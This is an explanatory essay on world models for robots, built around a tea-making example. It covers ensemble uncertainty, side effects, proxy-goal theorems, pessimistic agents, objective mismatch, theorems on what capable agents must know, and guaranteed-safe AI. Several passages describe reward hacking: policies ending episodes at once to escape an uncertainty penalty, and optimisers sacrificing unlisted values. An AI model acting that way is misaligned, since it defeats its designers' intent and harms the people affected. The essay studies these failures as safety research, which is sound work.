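One way to detect a doubtful prediction is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Such a group is an ensemble. Its members usually agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had to guess. The planner can subtract the disagreement from a plan's score:

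adjusted score = average predicted score − λ × disagreement

The planner subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the networks' scores from their average, so a larger λ makes it more cautious about plans on which the networks disagree. Suppose four of five networks predict that water will pass through the closed lid and give the plan that leaves it closed a score of 1, while the fifth gives it 0. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. All five give 0.75 to the plan that opens the lid first, so its score stays at 0.75. With λ = 1, the closed-lid plan drops to 0.4 and the robot opens the lid.

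Singh's measurements support using disagreement between the ensemble's members as a warning, but not as an estimate of the error's size. Over rollouts of 100 steps, disagreement ranked predictions by accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when disagreement was treated as a standard deviation, only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within it, compared with the 68 per cent expected if it were the right size. The ensemble also took about twice as long per step as a single network, even though its five members shared most of their layers. Five separate networks would take about five times as long as one.

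Members of an ensemble can also be wrong together. If no recording shows anyone pouring over a closed lid, all the networks may predict that the water goes in, and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Singh trained a five-member ensemble on the original recordings, then trained two policies inside it with the penalty. One policy stood still, and the other fell in every episode.

Too large a penalty for disagreement creates another loophole, because the policy can avoid the penalty by ending each episode immediately. In a simulator that Singh trained with six million steps of new data, the penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training.

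*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate how reliable each imagined rollout is, and gives the less reliable ones less weight in training. It beat earlier methods on a set of simulated tasks. But the network learned from hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss errors that its designers did not anticipate.

Another remedy is to collect fresh data after the policy has changed. A fixed simulator fails most often in the states that the changed policy visits, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), so new recordings help most there. Jiang and colleagues gathered 1,500 recordings with the original policy, trained the policy inside the world model, gathered 1,000 more recordings with the improved policy, and updated the model. This would correct the lid error, because the first real attempt would show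 water running over the counter. However, the robot has to make the mistake in a real kitchen, which is acceptable with cold water but not with boiling water.

### What the planner leaves out

Suppose a vase stands on the counter between the robot's arm and the kettle. The direct path is two metres long and knocks the vase over, and the path around it is five centimetres longer. If the model leaves out the vase, it predicts that both paths end with the gripper on the handle, so the robot takes the shorter one. The robot also takes the shorter path if the model includes the vase and correctly predicts that it will break, but the goal gives the vase no value. AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a negative side effect.

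The two faults need different repairs. If the vase is in the model, the designer can add a penalty for breaking it. That penalty has no effect when the model omits the vase, because no predicted state contains a broken one. The robot first needs a variable for the vase and a way to detect it. Omitting the vase can also stop the robot from making tea, for example if the vase's water runs into the socket, whereas giving the vase no value doesn't make any prediction wrong. Dennett's first robot had a third fault, which was that it knew about the bomb but never worked out that the bomb would move with the wagon.

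Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about attributes that are part of the state but missing from the goal. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one requires less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its score.

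The paper's example is a system that recommends videos. The people who run it care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The system's goal includes only the first two. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting amounts and no amount allowed below zero.

| | Start | Midway | End |
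|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quality of engagement | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Score the system maximises | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total value to the people | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better for everyone because it increases scarce attributes. From the midpoint on, its score keeps rising while the total value falls, ending lower than it started.

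The theorem gives conditions under which this kind of loss has no limit. The main one is that, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete goal of this kind, optimisation eventually takes the total value to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

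That last condition limits what the theorem implies for a tea robot. A vase can break only once, the robot can reach only a limited number of vases, and it stops when it has served the tea. The theorem describes optimisation that continues indefinitely, with attributes that can keep getting worse, which fits a recommendation system better than a single task like serving tea.

The theorem also does not cover a vase that is missing from the model. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, the robot sacrifices the unmentioned attributes to free resources for the ones it is scored on. A planner whose model has no vase can't work out that sacrificing the vase would help. It breaks the vase only if the best path happens to run through it. This harm is less systematic but harder to anticipate, because examining the robot's predictions beforehand would not reveal it.

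### Limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that isn't part of its goal. If the robot obeys, and its goal scores the included attributes as the person would, every increase in its score also makes the person better off. But the robot then has to recognise and preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. The rule could protect a vase that was left out of the goal, but only if the vase is in the robot's model. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the robot from making tea, because boiling a kettle changes the humidity of the room.

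The second remedy is for the person to keep revising the goal, each time listing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Small changes are then guaranteed to be improvements, but only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot may be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. Under further mathematical assumptions, combining frequent revision with a ban on changing unlisted attributes leads to the best possible state, though this, like every version of the remedy, requires the person to keep watching.

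Neither remedy helps with dangers that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95 per cent, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

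Suppose a robot's camera shows a dark shape beside the kettle. The robot has three models, which treat the shape as a shadow (probability 0.90), a vase (0.08) or a sleeping cat (0.02). Reaching straight for the kettle scores 1.0 if the shape is a shadow and 0.1 otherwise, while going around scores 0.85 in every case. An agent that averages over all three models reaches straight ahead, because its expected score is 0.91. A pessimistic agent ignores the third model, because the first two cover 98 per cent of the probability. It then compares the lowest score each action could get under those two models, 0.1 for reaching straight and 0.85 for going around, and goes around.

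A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person. The agent hands over control when it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better than its own pessimistic plan. Over time it consults the mentor less, and its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

The main safety result in "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, never cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to name the event. The agent can entertain a model that matches all its experience so far but predicts no reward once the event occurs. A pessimistic enough agent keeps this model in the set whose worst case it plans for, so it avoids the event.

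No computer can carry out the calculation behind the guarantee in general, so a real robot would have to approximate it and might lose the guarantee. The guarantee also requires one of the agent's models to be true, and a robot with a short list of kitchen variables can't meet that requirement. Novelty is also a poor guide to harm. In an unfamiliar kitchen, opening the cupboard is as unprecedented as breaking the vase, and if the mentor has already broken one vase, the guarantee no longer protects the others. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

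### Better prediction and worse control

Making the model more accurate on average can leave the robot worse at its task. Engineers train the model to predict the next state, then use it to earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls the gap between these two aims objective mismatch.

Lambert and colleagues showed that a model can predict recorded data more accurately and still lead to worse control. They used a simulated cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Their model was a network that assigned probabilities to possible next states, and a controller using it earned a reward of 176. They then searched for small changes to the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions on recorded data less accurate. One altered network predicted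 the data slightly better, but the controller using it earned only 98. The planned movements were much the same except at one moment, when a small difference in the predictions changed the outcome.

This was a deliberate attack, evaluated on five trials, so it shows that the mismatch can occur but not how often. But Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They found no clear relation between accuracy and reward when they measured accuracy across the full range of states. The relation was stronger when they measured accuracy only on recordings of expert behaviour.

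A world model's training score can improve while the agent using it performs worse, because the score averages over everything in the data, while control can depend on a few predictions that determine which action the agent chooses. For example, a kitchen model might become better at predicting steam, reflections and the swing of a cupboard door, but slightly worse at predicting whether the gripper has closed around the kettle's handle. The robot would then drop the kettle more often, even though the model's average error had fallen.

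Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best known path. The cart's controller then learned from fewer examples, but its results became more erratic with larger data sets. Training only on states very close to the path also hurt performance, because the model could not predict what would happen when the controller strayed from it. A more basic problem is that the method needs the best path in advance, and a robot that already had this path would have little need for a planner.

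Singh's audit found a mismatch between a simulator's accuracy and the success of policies trained in it, without any attack. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' simulator and trained each briefly on data from the physics program that would later test the policies. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Only two of the 18 became more accurate at 100 steps, so most of the improvement was limited to short-range predictions. But another simulator, trained from scratch on six million steps, was more accurate than the developers' version at one, eight and 100 steps, and no policy trained in Singh's from-scratch simulators walked.

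Singh also ran the developers' policy, which was known to walk, inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands. This test ranked the simulators by the quality of the policies they produced much better than eight-step accuracy did. The result comes from a secondary analysis of 19 closely related simulators, and the main tests Singh had planned in advance were inconclusive. The test also requires a policy that already works, so it can't be used for a task that no robot has yet learned.

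More accurate prediction helps when it concerns the effects of the robot's own actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared a video model trained to follow actions more closely with an earlier model, using the same starting policy and the same amount of practice for each. In a simulated task of emptying a bin, success rose from 52 to 65 per cent with the new model and to 57 per cent with the old one. On four tasks with physical robots, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with the new model, although each rate comes from only 25 trials.

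## How much of the world a capable agent must model

No agent can have a complete model of a kitchen, but an agent that knew nothing about kitchens would be unlikely to make tea in one. Several researchers have looked for the minimum knowledge an agent needs by asking what it must have learned about its environment if it succeeds at a wide range of goals.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the best-known answer in *General agents contain world models* (also circulated as "General agents need world models"). They prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal the approximate transition function of its environment. An observer who knows what the agent would do under each of a series of goals can estimate the transition probabilities, even if the agent is a single neural network with no separate model.

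### Depth and failure rate

The theorem applies when the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the full state and always respond to the same history and goal with the same action.

A goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. "Fill the kettle, switch it on, then pour" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

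The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 90 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 81 per cent of the time. An agent with δ = 0 may still fail often if the best policy does too. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within its failure rate δ on every goal up to depth n.

### How a choice reveals a probability

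Suppose an observer wants to know P, the probability that one push closes the lid of a kettle. The observer picks a number r and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- at most r of the next ten pushes close the lid, or
- more than r of them do.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. It then pushes the open lid ten times, opening it again whenever it closes.

If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six closures is 65 per cent, so an optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 6. The chance of more than seven is 38 per cent, so it chooses "at most r" when r is 7. The observer raises r one step at a time and notes where the first action changes. A change at 7 means P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The first action reveals the robot's choice, so the observer doesn't have to watch any of the pushes.

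A less capable robot may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, it could still choose "more than r" when r is 7, because a 38 per cent chance of success is more than 0.6 times the 62 per cent it could have had. The observer then gets a wider range for P and needs more pushes to narrow it.

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the open lid and one for the result, and the first action takes another. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21, and fifty make a goal of depth 101. The observer's estimate, P̂, satisfies

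|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

The agent's implied model must be more accurate when its goals are deeper or its failure rate is lower. But when P is 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is larger than P itself, so an estimate of zero is within the limit. In 60 per cent of the example's runs of fifty attempts, an event with a probability of 1 per cent never happens, so an optimal robot makes the same choices as it would if the event were impossible.

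The theorem therefore doesn't require an agent to learn about rare events. For the permitted error to fall below an event's probability P, the goal's depth must exceed about 2/P. The kettle faults in the earlier example each occur once in 5,000 attempts, so they would require goals with about 10,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues accept this, and say that agents that sometimes fail or can only handle goals of limited depth need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

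An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need to learn the probabilities of even common events. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful limits on any transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. For example, a robot that has to close a lid in one move only needs to know whether pushing or tapping is more likely to work. It will push whether the chances of success are 90 per cent for pushing and 60 per cent for tapping, or 9 and 6 per cent. The actual probabilities matter once it has to weigh a series of pushes against another plan, such as asking for help.

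### What "contains a world model" means

Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains the information needed for a world model. They acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. Their theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that agents cannot become general without learning a world model, which contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

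The either-or goals also closely resemble questions about probabilities. An agent that reliably picks the more likely alternative must have the odds roughly right, but a person can make good tea for years without knowing whether a lid closes on 65 or 75 per cent of pushes. Making good tea is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets the theorem's conditions.

The proof needs only n of these goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n. The method also worked on agents that broke its assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random wandering in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models recovered from the agents' choices still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

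*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that complete failure at some goals is normal. It proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is a sufficiently deep goal at which the agent fails more often than that. Small shortfalls multiply, so a robot that achieves one sub-goal 99 per cent as often as the best agent achieves a hundred repetitions of it only 37 per cent as often.

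Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the chance that a push closes the lid, its implied estimate of that chance must be accurate, even if it understands the toaster badly. In one comparison at depth 100, their formula limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, while the earlier formula limited it to 5.31.

One test of the idea used a simulated maze with 625 cells. With a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, the agent collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. A model can therefore be wrong about most of the maze and still be good enough for a task if it gets the critical steps right.

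### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that can't see the full state.

A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives fails half the time whatever P is, and its choices give no information about P. The extended theorem therefore requires the failure rate δ to be below 0.5, and it uses the alternative that the robot favours. The limits on the error are looser. At depth 101 with δ = 0, they are 0.11 for P = 0.5 and 0.046 for P = 0.01.

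Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P is 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (34 per cent likely) to one success (30 per cent), and one success to four failures in a row (24 per cent). From these two choices, the observer can infer that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

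The extension to hidden states is surprising because it applies even to a robot with its cameras covered. It works because the goals refer to the true state, whatever the robot sees, and have no deadline. In the theorem's idealised environment, a blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the open lid fifty times. Its only important decision is which alternative to choose at the start, which requires knowing P. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

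Cifuentes adds that agents judged only on observations may not need the true transition probabilities. If a goal requires only that the camera show a kettle on its base, the robot doesn't need to know whether the kettle is full. In the extreme case, where every state produces the same observation, nothing the agent does can affect what it observes, so an observer can learn nothing about the environment from its choices. He leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

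*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a partial answer by judging agents on bets about future observations. In the earlier example of the two identical kettles, the robot might have to bet on whether water will come out if it tips the left one. The chance is 90 per cent after a history in which somebody filled that kettle, and 10 per cent after one in which they filled the other.

A robot whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must bet the same way after both. If it bets on water, it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it wins 10 per cent of the time when it could have won 90 per cent. By the measure Nayebi uses, its average shortfall is (0 + 0.89)/2, or about 0.44. Tossing a coin gives the same average. Any robot with a smaller average shortfall on this pair of histories must remember something that distinguishes them.

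An observer can't infer exact probabilities from such bets alone, since a robot makes the same bet whether the chance of water is 60 or 90 per cent. The observer can find the probability by offering the robot a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds. Nayebi's result requires only a low average shortfall across the bets, not good performance on every one, which makes it easier to apply to real agents. But it covers only the distinctions that the bets test, so the robot can forget which kettle is full if no task depends on it.

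### Affordances

A robot may also be competent at only some actions in some situations. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) work out what such competence requires. They use the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that depends on both the agent and its surroundings.

In their version, every action has an intent, a probability distribution over the courses of events the agent means to bring about. The intent of "lift the kettle" covers the ways the kettle might end up in the gripper. A situation and an action form an affordance if what happens is close enough to the intent. Lifting the kettle is an affordance when the gripper is beside the handle, but not when it is across the room, where it would close on air.

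Khetarpal and colleagues then prove that an agent which reliably achieves a range of intents must have a partial model of its environment. The agent may fall short of the best possible success rate by up to ζ, and may do worse than that on a share δ of tasks. The error in the partial model then has a typical size of

φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))).

For tasks of depth 100, with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 2.8 per cent. The guarantee covers only affordances, the actions the robot can perform reliably. It applies to what happens when the robot grabs a wet handle only if the robot can do that reliably.

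A partial model can also make planning much faster. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of six actions, and the robot can choose from ten actions at each step. Random search takes a million attempts on average. If affordances narrow the choice to three actions, the average falls to 3⁶ = 729. But if one of the necessary actions is missing from the three, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues guard against this by occasionally trying the other actions. Their method adjusts how often it does this, and would need at most about 30,000 attempts here if the three actions were enough.

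In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together, and a language model predicted the result of each action. With the full model, the planner considered any action. With the partial model, the language model first listed the possible actions, and the planner considered only those.

| | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: average score in the search | 0 | 3.75 |
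| 3 blocks: steps to finish the task | More than 10 (never finished) | 5 |
| 5 blocks: reward when the arm acted | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
| 7 blocks: reward when the arm acted | −0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

With a perfect list of possible actions for three blocks, the search score rose to 5 and the arm finished in two steps. Each figure is an average of only four runs, and the planner could try only four simulations per search, which puts a method that has to consider every action at a disadvantage. The researchers also gave the language model hints, such as the rule that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a short list of sensible actions helps a planner with little time, but it doesn't test the theorem about what competent agents must know.

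In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but a less accurate list of affordances, and its performance collapsed. A tea robot that left "open the lid" off its list would fail in the same way, however well it could predict the flow of water.

### The assumptions in a kitchen

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for finite, stationary environments in which the agent can reach any state from any other, and a kitchen meets none of these conditions exactly.

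The number of states is the easiest to fix, because a designer can describe the kitchen with a finite list of variables, such as whether the lid is open. But P may then depend on something the list leaves out, just as the chance that a kettle switches on depended on whether the circuit breaker had tripped.

Stationarity means that P stays the same over time, but hinges wear, limescale builds up, and people move the cups. These changes hardly matter over a few minutes, so the assumption is a fair approximation for making a single cup of tea. It is much less plausible for goals that take thousands of steps, which are the ones that force an agent to learn about rare events.

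The theorem is about new goals in an environment the agent already knows, so an unfamiliar kitchen adds a difficulty. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a related result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, including knowledge of which variables cause which.

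The assumption that every state is reachable fails most seriously. The proof depends on returning to the starting state after each attempt, so it doesn't cover irreversible events. A robot can close a lid repeatedly, but if it drops a cup and the cup breaks, no action restores it. Some irreversible events are less obvious. In the Deferred Kitchen test from *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), early actions decide whether later parts of a task remain possible, often without any visible sign at the time.

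Nayebi's bets on observations avoid this problem because each needs only one attempt. A robot that has to bet on whether a cup would survive a fall needs to know something about cups, but someone has to think of including that bet.

When its assumptions fail, the theorem does not apply, and an agent might need to model either more or less of its environment than the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to require more. Cifuentes's remark about observations suggests that some tasks require less. Both could be right, because a robot faces more hidden causes in a kitchen than in a 20-state simulation, but making tea does not depend on most of them.

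### Competence and guarantees

A robot can be highly competent and still be unsafe, because rare events have little effect on its average success. Suppose it scalds someone once in every 1,000 cups. Its success rate drops by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a household that drinks five cups a day has an 84 per cent chance of at least one scald in a year. A model recovered from the robot's choices at depth 101 wouldn't help, because the permitted error for a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

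Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when safety matters most. Lu and colleagues warn that where the agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. If a robot avoids the left-hand tap, for instance, the observer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the tap is broken or the robot is bad at planning.

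A world model used to guarantee safety has to cover rare events. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the tea robot, the specification might be that boiling water touches a person less than once in a million cups. If the world model omits the kettle's loose lid, the robot could scald people more often than that even though the proof is valid.

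In his 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can establish facts about a model but not about the physical world. A strong guarantee about the world would also need detailed measurements of its current condition, which nobody can obtain for most of the dangers that concern people. The guarantee would stop holding as conditions changed, unless someone kept inspecting the equipment.

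Proponents reply that they claim safety only relative to a model, and that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range instead of a single probability, as long as the true probability lies within the range. Suppose tests show that the gripper slips at most once in 1,000 lifts, and that a locking lid lets water out in at most one slip in 100. Then a slip causes a spill at most once in 100,000 lifts, whatever the exact rates are. Engineers can also restrict the robot to a narrow task and make it stop when its observations don't fit the model.

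This reply works better for inaccurate numbers than for missing causes. Engineers can support the claim about slips by testing. About 3,000 lifts without a slip would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, if the test conditions match those in the home. But neither figure covers a child who runs into the robot's arm. Widening the range doesn't help if the model has no variable for the child, and the robot may not have time to stop after the collision.

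In 2026 the research is still far from providing a guarantee for a household robot. Lu and colleagues describe their certification as a scoped audit. It requires the true probability of each transition it checks, or a reliable estimate from a simulator or recorded data. They note that methods for verifying safety during operation usually need either a known model or conservative limits on how the environment can behave, so these methods don't apply to a completely unknown environment without further assumptions. Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple set up a programme on guaranteed safety, funded Cifuentes's paper.

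Engineers can obtain the estimates that certification requires for a kettle on a test bench. But for a kitchen the robot has never entered, they would have to rely on limits that hold across kitchens, such as the temperature of boiling water and the maximum force the arm can exert.

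## When a variable can be left out

Most of the things in a kitchen don't affect the task of making tea. To leave them out of a robot's model, a designer needs a test for which variables do affect the task. Researchers have proposed several tests, and some let the robot ignore far more than others.

A rule that treats several different states as one is a state abstraction. Six yes/no variables are enough to compare such rules:

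- there is water in the kettle
- the water is hot
- there is a bag in the cup
- the tea is made
- the radio is on
- the cup is blue

The six binary variables have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The robot can fill the kettle with cold water, switch it on, put a tea bag in the cup, or pour. Switching the kettle on heats any water in it. Pouring makes tea if the water is hot and the cup holds a tea bag, and otherwise does nothing. The robot earns a reward of 1 for making the tea, which ends the task. Other people in the house switch the radio on and off.

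### Same rewards and same consequences

The strictest rule in common use is bisimulation. In the form given by *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group C,

r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a) and P(next state in C | s₁, a) = P(next state in C | s₂, a).

Two states belong in the same group only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. Because this definition refers to the groups it defines, a computer starts with groups that are too large and splits them.

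For the tea task, the method first groups states that give the same reward for each action. This separates the states in which pouring earns the reward (hot water, a bag in the cup, no tea yet) from all the others. It then splits off the states that are one action away from that group, such as those with hot water but no bag. The next two rounds split off the states two and three actions away, and after that no group splits again.

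No round separates two states that differ only in the radio or the colour of the cup, so the model can drop both variables, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 states. Merging individual states reduces the number further. The tea is made in eight of the 16, and these form one group because the task is over. Two of the other eight can't occur, because they describe hot water in an empty kettle. The remaining six stay separate, which makes seven groups in total.

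If the person now wants tea in the blue cup, pouring into a white cup earns no reward, so the first round already separates states by colour. The model needs five variables and 32 states, but can still omit the radio. Even the strictest rule depends on the reward, so a model that was exactly right for one request can lack a variable needed for the next.

A robot that can't see the full state has to apply the rule for leaving out a variable to its history of observations and actions, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) does. With the two identical steel kettles, the robot has to remember which one someone filled, but not whether the water came from the tap or a jug.

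### Same values or the same best action

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the rules then in use into five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can see the full state.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short follow-up by the same researchers, restates the types and their guarantees. The table lists the types from strictest to loosest, and those after bisimulation compare values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect for taking that action and then following some policy. The best achievable value assumes the best policy.

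| States merge if they share | Planning with merged states | Learning by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group (bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best achievable value of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal policy, but value estimates may never settle |
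| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Two states can have the same optimal value for every action even though the actions have different consequences. Suppose limescale half blocks one kettle's spout, so it always fills the cup halfway. Another kettle has a loose lid, so it fills the cup half the time and spills everything the other half. If the reward comes when the person drinks, and is 1 for a full cup and 0.5 for half a cup, pouring is worth 0.5 with either kettle and giving up is worth 0. A rule based on optimal values merges the two states, but bisimulation keeps them separate because pouring leads to different results. The merge does no harm until the person asks the robot above all not to spill. The kettle with the blocked spout is then better, but the merged state doesn't show which kettle the robot is holding.

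Grouping states only by their best action discards more information than bisimulation does. Suppose the robot always deals with the water before the bag. If the kettle is empty, the best action is to fill it whether or not there is already a bag in the cup, so this method merges those two states. The whole task shrinks to five groups, one for each of the four actions and one for finished tea. Bisimulation keeps the two states apart because making the tea takes three more actions if the bag is in the cup and four if it isn't. The difference matters if the person says, "Just put a bag in the cup and I'll do the rest," because the robot has already done that in only one of the two states.

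The loosest rule, which merges states that share the same best action, can also ruin planning when the task stays the same. Suppose a kitchen has a fast kettle and a slow one. The robot's best action at either kettle is to press the switch, so the rule merges the two positions. At the door, the robot has to decide which kettle to walk to, but its model predicts the same merged state at the end of both walks. Recording the value of the best action as well would keep the two positions separate.

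Walsh and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid world with four variables (two coordinates, a colour and a counter). The rule based on best values kept three of them, the rule based on the best action and its value kept two, and the rule based on the best action alone kept one coordinate. Planning with only that coordinate produced a policy that was suboptimal in the full problem. A record of best actions stores a finished plan compactly, but it may not contain enough information to work out the plan.

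### Correct values from an incorrect model

A designer can also leave the states alone and relax what the model has to predict. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner uses a model for. Given a policy π and a function v that scores states, the planner computes

E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

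the expected reward for the next action plus the expected score of the state that follows. The factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result in every state, for every policy and every scoring function in a chosen set.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose pressing the switch of a faulty kettle boils the water 60 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it cold. One function scores boiling water 1, lukewarm water 0.6 and cold water 0. A model that always predicts lukewarm water is never right, but it gives the correct expected score of 0.6. A second function, for the danger of scalding, scores boiling water 1 and the others 0. The correct expected score is again 0.6, but the model gives 0, so it is no longer value-equivalent when both functions count. Among models of these three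 outcomes, only one with the true probabilities gives the correct expected score for both functions.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the designer adds policies and functions, and that with enough independent ones only the true model is left. The theorem by Richens and colleagues similarly implies that an agent that must handle more goals has to know more of the transition function.

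Value equivalence helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared it with maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model to observed transitions. They used three simple tasks, which were navigating a grid of four rooms, catching a falling ball, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-based models generally led to better policies, and in the room and ball tasks their advantage was largest when the model was most limited. Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the chosen class of models contains one. This fits the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues found, in which better predictions led to worse control.

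The designer still has to choose the policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues suggest using the functions the agent can represent, because a model that is correct for those is as good as any other model for that agent. In some experiments they used the values of randomly generated policies. If nothing in the reward depends on scalding, neither choice guarantees a function that does.

### Noise that changes by itself

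A designer can rule out the radio without computing any values. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, define exogenous noise using the example of an agent that walks along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows ducks, ripples and changing sunlight, which its actions don't affect and which have no bearing on its task. The full state splits into a part s that the agent can influence and a part ξ that is noise, and

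P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(ξ′ | ξ).

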